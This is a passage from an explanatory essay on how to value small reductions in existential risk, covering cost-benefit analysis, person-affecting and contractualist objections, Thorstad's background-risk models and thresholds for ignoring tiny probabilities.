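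2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Agencies derive such figures from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

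About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so they would receive $517 billion of the benefit. The package passes the test even if benefits to future generations and foreigners are ignored.

The argument's weak point is the claim that the package would reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the current evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. Still, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.062 points, a thirtieth of the total. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, though by their own figures that would remove more than a quarter of the risk.

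About 94% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise are for pandemic measures, which have independent support. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

Cost-benefit analysis also shows why so few people do this work out of self-interest. At the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, Amina's 10 microdooms would be worth about $39 billion to all Americans together but only $118 to her. Shulman and Thornley likewise point out that few people would benefit personally from working to make the world safer, even though many would benefit from a safer world.

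On Bostrom's premises, $400 billion would be far too little. If the whole 0.1-point reduction were in existential risk, it would be worth 10 trillion lives, and governments ought to make almost any sacrifice for it. Shulman and Thornley think that longtermism "overshoots" in this way. They suggest that following it could lead governments to build self-sufficient underground colonies, pay researchers to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. Voters would reject this, so no democratic government could keep it up.

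They also think that a government would gain little extra safety by going so far, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each measure tends to make the others less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point. But once a government has halved one, halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

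The exception is spending that does little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund these only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If the average American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

A longtermist may not agree that the remaining gap in safety is small. If ordinary cost-benefit analysis left 10 avoidable microdooms, preventing them would be worth 100 billion lives on Bostrom's premises. Shulman and Thornley's better argument is that longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want. This limits what longtermists should ask of governments, but not what Amina may do with her own career or savings.

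### People who will never exist

Unlike Shulman and Thornley's argument, Bostrom's depends on a view about future generations. On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist, so their absence isn't a loss for anyone. On these views, creating happy people is therefore not a benefit, and Bostrom's tiny reduction is worth 82 lives instead of 100 million.

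The usual reply starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly throughout her life, because of what it would do to her. If never existing can't be worse for a person than a happy life, it is hard to see how it can be better for her than a miserable one. Defenders can say that future misery counts and future happiness does not, but they then have to explain the difference, and also why extinction would not be good, since it would prevent a great many miserable lives.

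A second difficulty is the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up resources and this makes life worse 200 years later, but the policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children. The people alive in 200 years would never have existed under a different policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, yet it seems clearly wrong. A defender can avoid this problem by comparing how well off future people would be under each policy, whoever they are, while still denying that it matters whether any future people exist. She would then have reason to care about improving the future, as MacAskill does, but would count only existing people when valuing a reduction in extinction risk.

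In one survey that Shulman and Thornley report, respondents tended to judge that creating happy people is good. In another, 23% judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wipes humanity out. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The surveys suggest that Bostrom's premise isn't eccentric, but they can't show that it is true, and the highest figure depends on assuming a very good future.

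Someone who is undecided might give Bostrom's view a small weight. Even a 1% chance that he is right makes his tiny reduction worth a million lives in expectation, far more than the 82 lives that everyone can agree on. This assumes that lives under the two moral theories can be measured on one scale. It also lets the theory with the largest numbers dominate the decision, which many people would distrust.

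This dispute matters less for most individuals than they might expect from the size of the numbers. On a person-affecting view, Amina's contribution is worth 82,000 lives instead of 100 billion, but that could still easily be the most good she can do.

### One large claim against millions of small ones

Contractualism also challenges the 82,000. In its best-known version, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and contractualists compare these objections one at a time. They would save one life rather than cure a hundred headaches, or even a billion, because they weigh each headache against the death separately.

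Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, applies this to small reductions in risk. Her philanthropist, Arthur, can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI security research that will reduce the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it improves each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million. The operation takes each patient from certain death to almost certain survival. If Arthur looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen (the ex ante perspective), the patients have by far the strongest claims. Curran concludes that he is obliged to pay for the operation.

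Some philosophers allow smaller claims to add up if they are close enough in strength to the largest one. Curran tests whether a claim is close enough by asking if a person may refuse to bear the smaller burden when bearing it would spare someone else the larger one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He has to cross, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. So Curran thinks a tiny risk of death is too weak a claim to count against near-certain death, however many people share the risk.

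Contractualists can instead take an ex post perspective, which considers the people who end up harmed, whoever they turn out to be. This would favour the research if the citizens' risks were independent, because Arthur could then expect it to save about 50 lives. But a catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one, so if he treats the patients, he can be almost certain that nobody will die as a result. The citizens have 100 million complaints of death, but each is discounted by 99.99995%, and Curran again finds them too weak to compete with the patients' complaints.

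Curran's argument seems to have an implausible implication. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city. The government could fund an engineering project that would protect them, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, or use the money to cure one dying man, Donald. Her argument seems to require the government to cure Donald, which she accepts would be very hard to believe.

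Curran offers two possible solutions. The first is that a government that protects many cities against many disasters can expect to save lives eventually, so it may be able to justify the whole programme even if it can't justify each project. But she sees two problems with this. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems clearly worthwhile, yet a complaint discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. A useless project could also be justified by attaching it to a successful programme. The second solution is that methods such as earthquake-resistant building are known to work, and only the timing of the disaster is uncertain. Over a long enough period, they will almost certainly save someone. She doesn't think the same is true of attempts to control the far future, where it is uncertain whether the methods work at all.

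Curran denies that the first answer also works for existential risk, because each project changes the odds so little that a programme would need an impractical number of them. Whether this is right depends on how much the whole programme can achieve. Suppose that everyone working on AI safety could together reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. Each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe would fall by 10 percentage points. Harry would not have to take a 10% chance of death to save the child, so claims of this size pass Curran's test. Those who allow such claims to be added together could therefore support the programme, though strict contractualists would still put Donald first.

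The objection also applies only if someone has a larger claim on the same resources. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the average American about $1,200 and reduce her risk of death by about one in 1,800. Nobody has a complaint against the package if taxpayers would otherwise keep the money and each thinks the reduction is worth the price. But if the government would otherwise spend the money on patients who will die without treatment, those patients have a strong complaint.

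Amina's case depends on whether her hospital can replace her. If patients die because nobody replaces her, each of them has a far stronger complaint than anyone whose risk she reduces by one in 100,000. If the hospital finds an equally good doctor, her patients lose nothing. Donors rarely face a choice as stark as Arthur's, because many health charities also work by reducing small risks. A bed net protects a child who would probably have survived without it, although it lowers her risk of death by much more than a fraction of a microdoom.

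## How later risks change the value of a reduction today

Bostrom's estimate of 10 billion lives per microdoom would be right if averting a catastrophe secured humanity's whole future. Thorstad objects that people who survive this century will have to survive later centuries too. If those centuries are just as dangerous, averting a catastrophe now probably postpones extinction by only a few hundred years.

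### The value of surviving one century

Thorstad develops the objection in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a simple model from Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and the risk of catastrophe is the same in every century, *r*. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Let *S* be the expected value of getting through this century. Humanity gains *v*, and then has a probability of 1 − *r* of getting through the next century, which would put it in the same position again:

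*S* = *v* + (1 − *r*)*S*

This gives *S* = *v* / *r*. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, this one and an average of four more. If the risk is 2%, it is worth fifty centuries.

Someone who lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount *d* raises the probability of *S* by *d*, so she gains *dv* / *r*. If she lowers the risk by a fraction *f*, the absolute reduction is *fr* and the gain is *fv*. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, and eliminating it is worth only one century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

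If a century of human life is worth 10 billion lives, one microdoom is worth 50,000 lives at a constant risk of 20% per century and 500,000 at 2%. Bostrom's figure is 200,000 times the value in the 20% case.

In this model, a given absolute reduction in risk is worth less when the danger is greater, for the same reason that curing a patient's pneumonia adds less to her life if she also has a failing heart. This differs from the usual view that greater danger makes prevention more important.

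Whether pessimism lowers the value of a person's work depends on whether the work removes a fixed amount of risk or a fixed share of it. If Amina averts 10 microdooms whatever the starting risk, pessimism makes her contribution worth less. But in Hazem's model, each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk, so he averts more microdooms when the risk is higher, though each is worth less. If AI were the only existential risk and recurred every century, these two effects would cancel out. His work would be worth about 24,000 lives whether the risk was 0.75% or 25%, and his mistake about Samotsvety's estimate would have made no difference.

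Even 50,000 lives per microdoom is a good return at the prices effective altruists have suggested. A donor would pay $20 per life at $100 million per basis point, or $200 at $1 billion, compared with about $5,000 through the best global health charities. Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may be valuable without being astronomically valuable. For people who count only those alive today, the estimate of 8,200 lives per microdoom doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries, so the dispute doesn't affect it.

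Future centuries might also be worth more than this one if they have more people or better lives. Thorstad considers two kinds of growth. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, a microdoom is worth 250,000 lives at a risk of 20% per century and 25 million at 2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 2.25 million and about 2.5 billion. Growth makes every reduction more valuable, but the increase is much larger for optimists than for pessimists, because pessimists don't expect humanity to survive until the best centuries.

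### If the danger is temporary

Thorstad takes the "time of perils" hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, more seriously than any other reply. It holds that risk is high now because humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and that if we survive this period, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there.

If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving this century is worth *v* / 0.0001, or 10,000 centuries, and one microdoom gains 100 million lives. This century's risk then no longer appears in the calculation, so someone who is very pessimistic about this century can value a microdoom as highly as anyone else.

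If the danger lasts longer, humanity has to survive more dangerous centuries before it reaches safety. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, derives a formula for this. Let *N* be the number of dangerous centuries and *r<sub>l</sub>* the risk per century afterwards. For an absolute reduction *d* in this century's risk, the gain is

*dv*[(1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>) / *r* + (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>(1 − *r<sub>l</sub>*) / *r<sub>l</sub>*]

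The first term in the brackets is the value of the dangerous centuries. The second is the value of the safe period, multiplied by the chance of reaching it after surviving this century. With a risk of 20% in each dangerous century, one microdoom is worth the following numbers of lives:

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
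| 1 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 2 | 810,000 | 8 million | 80 million |
| 5 | 440,000 | 4.1 million | 41 million |
| 10 | 180,000 | 1.4 million | 13 million |
| 20 | 64,000 | 190,000 | 1.5 million |
| 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 |

A microdoom is worth tens of millions of lives only if the risk becomes about two thousand times smaller within a few centuries and stays that small. At 0.01% per century, humanity would last a million years on average. If the risk went back up to 20% after 100,000 years, the 100 million lives in the top row would fall to fewer than 10 million.

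### Why Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall

Pessimists think existential risk is high because new technology is so destructive. Thorstad points out that future technology will be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. A pessimist who expects the risk to fall has to explain how humanity will learn to control technologies that don't exist yet.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that they give few details and tries to supply some. Countries might unite and start to care about the survival of everyone instead of only their own citizens. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty, which is much too little to explain the required fall in risk. Governments might also become more patient, but voters would probably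 reject one that cared much more about the distant future than they do.

Thorstad thinks the best argument that existential risk will fall is probably an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so a rational society spends a growing share of its resources on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires the best possible allocation of resources, but each country would rather let others pay for the world's safety.

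Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets at once. But Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six, with all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand and climate change at one in a thousand. Most of his total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, so solving the other risks would leave humanity in nearly as much danger.

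In 2022 Thorstad also set aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils by controlling the other dangers. That is a large omission, because many pessimists have this in mind. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work posted on a forum, distinguishes risks that continue for as long as we are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. Superintelligent AI may kill everyone when it arrives, but if it doesn't, or if nobody can build it, the danger may not come back. Treating it as a risk that humanity faces every century would then exaggerate the long-run danger.

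The distinction helps the pessimist less than it might seem. If AI risk vanished after this century but Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics remained in every later century, a microdoom would be worth about 330,000 lives, far short of 100 million. For it to be worth 100 million, a well-behaved AI system would have to suppress nearly all the other risks too, for roughly a million years.

### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

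Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, published in *Ethics* in 2024, examines how other writers calculate the value of reducing existential risk and mostly sets aside the time of perils. He argues that they confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in one century, ignore other dangers, and assume that the population will be as large as it can be.

Thorstad's first accusation is against Bostrom, whose scenario lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving that long at a constant risk, humanity would need a risk of less than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million). Many longtermists think the risk this century is 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. So the reduction Bostrom presents as tiny would require an enormous improvement in safety, most of it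 in centuries that nobody alive today can influence.

This is a serious problem for Bostrom if later centuries are as dangerous as this one. But if they will be safe anyway, lowering this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> lowers the billion-year risk by almost as much, and the reduction really is tiny. A commenter on a forum copy of Thorstad's blog post imagined ten centuries with a 10% risk in each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. With Bostrom's population of a billion, one microdoom this century would then be worth about 390 million lives. The commenter gave this sort of future a probability of at least 5%, which would still make the microdoom worth about 19 million lives.

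Thorstad uses a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to show what happens when people ignore other dangers. They supposed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and that such a catastrophe would destroy 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. In the most favourable of their three models, saving a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5. But people saved from a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. By comparison, the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

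In the other two models, biological catastrophes are much rarer, and the same corrections raise the cost to between $35,000 and $3.1 million per year of life. If the total risk is 1% instead of 20%, the cost in the favourable model is $13 to $50 per year of life, which is again lower than that of the health charities.

These results depend at least as much on how much it costs to reduce the risk as on the background risk. In the favourable model, $250 billion averts between 50 and 200 microdooms, so each costs at least $1.25 billion, more than a thousand times the price at which Zhang was comfortable funding a project. Even with a background risk of 20%, someone who can find work as cheap as Zhang hoped for would still do better funding it than giving to the health charities.

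The last accusation concerns population. MacAskill imagines 10 billion people in each century for 500 million years. Thorstad cites the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. A microdoom could then add at most 30,000 future lives, even if humanity faced no other risks. High-fertility groups might eventually reverse the decline, but Thorstad notes that their birth rates are also falling quickly, and that their children don't always want large families themselves.

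Thorstad also tests a very optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity settles the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. With Tarsney's assumptions, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same money spent on global health if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

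"Mistakes" is a strong word for these choices. Bostrom multiplied correctly, but he assumed that humanity would otherwise be safe for a billion years and that its population would not shrink. Thorstad shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on those forecasts. His own forecasts are also uncertain, and a birth rate that stays the same for centuries is hardly more certain than a constant risk.

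### A small chance of lasting safety

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that longtermists don't need to show that lasting safety is likely. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce existential risk to nearly zero, and a 10% chance that, after averting one catastrophe, we survive long enough to do so. Averting the catastrophe is then a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10<sup>52</sup> people. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same reply about population, arguing that even if humanity has only a 1% chance of filling the space available to it, the value falls by only another factor of a hundred.

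The reply also works with much smaller probabilities. If there is a 1% chance that risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, and otherwise it stays at 20%, one microdoom is worth about a million lives, nearly all from the scenario where risk falls. The chance of lasting safety would have to be below about one in 2,000 for it to add fewer lives than the 50,000 in the constant-risk model. Thorstad's 2022 claim that the time of perils hypothesis was "probably false" is therefore far too weak to justify using 50,000.

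Uncertainty about the level of risk has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the 0.1% figure is at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, because humanity would have a 37% chance if the lower rate is right. Using the average of the two rates would give only 0.4%.

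Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that people can't assign a probability like 1% to a claim without arguing for it. The versions of the hypothesis that produce the largest values require that risk is very high now, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and that it will stay low for a million years or longer. Countless other stories about the future are possible, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. He would give a probability below 10<sup>−100</sup>, for example, to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

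Thorstad was also answering the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who replied that lasting safety is much more credible than the carols. Chappell said he had been explaining how expected value works and had not tried to persuade anyone who thinks the probability is negligible. They could still disagree about how likely lasting safety is. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests 5% to 10% but acknowledges that this is only a subjective judgment.

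Thorstad's stronger point is that longtermists can't keep making this concession. If they accept a hundredfold discount for the time of perils, another for population and more for doubts about ethics, even a huge value becomes small. Five discounts of that size would reduce Bostrom's 10 billion lives per microdoom to one. But the discounts apply only to the value that depends on the doubtful claims, not to the 8,200 lives per microdoom among people already alive.

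### Effects that fade

Thorstad's models mostly assume that an action lowers this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. A study by Rethink Priorities drops this assumption and examines how long an action's effects last, which it calls persistence. A law restricting the computing power used for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years. If a law lowers the yearly risk by one microdoom, it averts about 5 microdooms if it lasts five years and about 50 if it lasts fifty.

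Making an effect last longer brings diminishing returns. At a constant risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. By Thorstad's formula, cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth five-ninths of a century, less than six times as much. Rethink Priorities concludes that an action's effects must be fairly persistent for it to have great value, which may be implausible. If the danger is temporary, though, an action can have great value as long as its effect lasts until the danger has passed.

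The study also considers futures in which the danger passes and then returns. It calls each dangerous period a "great filter", and the time of perils is the case with only one. If humanity faced three more filters soon after this century, with a 50% chance of surviving each, a microdoom would be worth about an eighth of the 100 million lives it would be worth with only one.

Some effective altruists make the stronger claim that preventing extinction mainly makes slightly better futures more likely. If Amina helps to prevent a deadly pandemic in 2060, humanity might be more likely to die out in 2100 instead, but hardly more likely to last a million years. They point out that the measurable effects of other interventions, such as health programmes, seem to disappear within decades or centuries.

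Rescuing a healthy young swimmer from drowning usually gives her decades of life, while rescuing someone with several fatal illnesses may give him only a few weeks. Similarly, how long humanity benefits from avoiding extinction today depends on the risks it faces afterwards. We therefore can't estimate that benefit without considering whether we live in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that will later fall. The record of health programmes isn't much help, because they were never meant to prevent extinction, and humanity's survival would clearly affect everything that comes later.

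### When the risk itself discourages prevention

Even if reducing extinction risk is very valuable, awareness of the risk may make people less willing to invest in reducing it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how the chance of dying affects people's patience. In each period, humanity dies out with probability *M*. If it survives, each person dies with probability *m*. A selfish person doesn't care which of these kills her, so she discounts the future at a rate of about *m* + *M* per period.

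Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself is more patient, because new children replace the family members who die. If the family stays the same size, she can ignore *m*. She still discounts at a rate of *M*, because extinction would kill the whole family at once.

Suppose an investment will pay off in 50 years. At an extinction risk of 0.2% a year, there is a 90% chance that anyone will be around to benefit, but at 1% a year the chance is only 61%. People who learn that the risk is higher than they thought therefore have a reason to spend more now and invest less, including in prevention. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes, along with the common habit of dismissing dangers that have never happened. They derive the effect mathematically, so we don't yet know how strongly real people respond this way.

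The arithmetic is the same as Thorstad's. If each period is worth *u* to a family of constant size, the family's expected future is worth *u* / *M*, just as surviving the century was worth *v* / *r*. A fixed absolute reduction in the next period's risk is therefore worth less when the risk is high, but removing a fixed share of the risk is worth the same however high it is. The discouraging effect is small for work that produces results soon. At a risk of 1% a year, a vaccine that will be ready in five years keeps 95% of its value.

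## Whether some probabilities are too small to count

All the estimates so far multiply a value by a probability, however small. Amina's 10 microdooms are worth 82,000 present lives by this method, although there is a 99.999% chance that her work won't decide whether humanity survives. Some philosophers think the method fails when probabilities are small enough, and that a reasonable person may treat such probabilities as zero.

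### Pascal's mugging

The best-known reason for doubt is a story that Bostrom published in 2009, based on informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. In the version in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) extra happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But if ten livres are worth one happy day to him, he gains in expectation by paying, as long as he thinks the stranger has more than a 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> chance of keeping the promise. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more days.

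Pascal could insist that the probability is exactly zero. Kosonen replies that someone who updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so Pascal would still have to disbelieve after visiting the Seventh Dimension several times. Pascal could also say that bigger promises are less believable. This works only if the probability he assigns falls at least as fast as the promise grows, so that 10<sup>19</sup> days are at most a tenth as likely as 10<sup>18</sup>, and so on for every larger promise.

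Fanaticism is the view that, for any finite good, any probability above zero of a large enough good is better than having the first good for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value is a fanatic in this sense, because a probability *p* of a good *U* has more expected value than a certain good *u* whenever *U* is greater than *u* / *p*. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives an example that doesn't involve magic. The choice is between certain peace and prosperity for life on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and a gamble with one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of something even better and instant annihilation otherwise. A fanatic takes the gamble if the prize is large enough.

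Kosonen also retells the philosopher Dylan Balfour's version of Pascal's mugging, which is closer to this subject. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly disease. He says that the brewery that makes his favourite ale also develops vaccines, and that it will lose its electricity unless somebody spends another £2. The question is whether Pascal should buy him a pint to save humanity.

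Expected value gives a sensible answer here because Pascal has better uses for the money. If reducing existential risk by one basis point costs $100 million, giving $2 to a good project has a 1 in 500 billion chance of saving the world, and the stranger's story is surely less likely than that. Kosonen accepts this reply but notes that it fails if Pascal knows he won't donate the money. It also fails against the first mugger, who can always offer more than the alternative.

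### Thresholds for ignoring a chance

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should ignore cases with a very small probability. He was trying to solve a puzzle about a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands on heads and wins $2<sup>*n*</sup> if this takes *n* tosses. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. Monton (2019) revives Bernoulli's proposal in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people who maximise expected utility in such cases will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason, and that they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

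Ignoring small probabilities requires a threshold, and Kosonen reports three. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours, which he thought nobody would worry about. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that won't happen. With his threshold, Bernoulli's game is worth about $50.

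In microdooms, Buffon's threshold is 100 and Condorcet's is 6.9. If a person applies them to her own chance of averting a catastrophe, the earlier estimates come out as follows:

| Contribution | Chance of averting a catastrophe | Buffon | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more career in a field of 350 (49 microdooms) | 1 in 20,400 | Ignore | Count |
| One more career in a field of 1,100 (16 microdooms) | 1 in 62,500 | Ignore | Count |
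| The same career, if replaceable and partly obsolete (2 microdooms) | 1 in 500,000 | Ignore | Ignore |
| $10,000 a year for 30 years, at $100 million per basis point (0.3 microdooms) | 1 in 3.3 million | Ignore | Ignore |

All four are large enough to count under Monton's threshold, which is half a billionth of a microdoom. Kosonen cites an estimate that NASA's search for dangerous asteroids cut extinction risk by at least 1 in 2,000 trillion for every $100 spent. That lower bound equals Monton's threshold.

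Monton thinks that the threshold is subjective within reason. If so, two equally altruistic people could agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether to take the job, and neither would be making a mistake. But Buffon and Condorcet were asking what risk of his own death on a particular day a man would ignore, not considering a risk to billions of people. A probability small enough for one person to ignore may still be worth acting on when it applies to everyone at once.

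### Low risks and a small future

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring small probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism, and considers three arguments to the contrary.

According to the low risks argument, existential catastrophes are so unlikely that we should ignore them. Kosonen answers that the estimates are much higher than that. Ord's estimate of one in six is well above all of these thresholds, and so is 1 in 1,000, which Kosonen considers a very conservative figure for an AI catastrophe this century. She puts the chance that an asteroid causes extinction this century much lower, at 1 in 15 billion.

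She also doubts that applying a simple threshold gives a clear answer about any of these risks. If we spread Ord's one in six evenly over the century, the chance of a catastrophe in any particular hour is about 1 in 5 million. Someone who applies Condorcet's threshold to each hour separately will ignore all of them, and so ignore a risk they know to be one in six. There is no obvious reason to describe the catastrophe by the century rather than by the hour.

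Kosonen therefore considers a better version, tail discounting. Instead of dropping unlikely outcomes one by one, a person ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, up to the threshold probability. How finely she divides the outcomes makes no difference, because dividing them doesn't change their order. Extinction this century is probably not at either end, because some futures would be better and others, full of human or animal suffering, would be worse. If both kinds are likely enough to count, then extinction counts too, even if it is very unlikely.

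The small future argument concerns what is at stake. If we ignore unlikely prospects such as settling space or creating digital minds, there may be too few future people for longtermism to be true. Kosonen tests this with Shivani, who has $10,000 to give away. By buying bed nets, she can save 2.5 lives. Kosonen then works out how many people would have to live in the far future for other donations to do better:

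| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in this century's extinction risk | Future lives needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Detecting asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion |

With a population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, humanity would have to last about 900,000 years for pandemic work to do better than bed nets, and about 600 million years for asteroid detection to do so. For AI safety work, it would have to last only 182 years after the present century. Humanity can expect to last that long if the risk of extinction is below 0.38% a year, and Ord's estimate of one in six per century is equivalent to 0.18% a year.

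So the AI case doesn't depend on an astronomical future, and it still holds under the high constant risk that Thorstad uses against Bostrom. Kosonen also deliberately assumes an unfavourable price. She supposes that $1 billion removes 1% of a 0.1% risk, so removing a basis point of risk costs $10 billion, a hundred times the price Zhang was comfortable with. Shivani's other two options do depend on humanity lasting a very long time, but a threshold excludes those futures only if the chance of reaching them is below it. Someone who gives lasting safety a 1% chance has to count it even on Buffon's threshold.

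### The chance of making a difference

The no difference argument bears most directly on individuals. In this argument, a person applies the threshold to the chance that her own act determines whether a catastrophe happens.

If Shivani gives $10,000 to AI safety, there are three possibilities: AI causes a catastrophe whatever she does, it doesn't cause one whatever she does, or her donation determines whether it does. The third has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If she ignores it, the donation achieves nothing in the remaining cases, so she should buy bed nets instead. This result doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future or how likely a catastrophe is.

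Kosonen's first reply is that this rule also depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. The ways in which a donation might prevent a catastrophe need not be grouped together, since some would save a better future than others. If Shivani divides them by how much good would result, each group might have a negligible probability even when their total probability is high.

Dividing possibilities by value can also make her choose a plan that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose that humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and that she ignores anything with a probability just above 2% or less. Two space programmes cost the same:

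- Programme A has a 3% chance of extending humanity's future to two billion years and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion.
- Programme B has a 4% chance of two billion years and a 1% chance of five billion. It has the same result as A except in one case, with a probability of 1%, where A gives five billion years and B only two.

A is clearly better. But when Shivani compares each programme with doing nothing, she ignores the chance of a five-billion-year future in both. That leaves A with an expected future of 1.03 billion years and B with 1.04 billion, so she picks B.

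The threshold in this example is absurdly high, as Kosonen says, but the same problem can arise with a lower one. Someone might still find a way to divide up the possibilities that avoids the problem, so she gives a second reply that doesn't depend on how they are divided. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it and a small cost to fire. Suppose there are a million systems, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. But each operator's own chance is below Condorcet's threshold, so an operator who ignores chances that small won't fire, to save the cost. If all the operators reason this way, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth.

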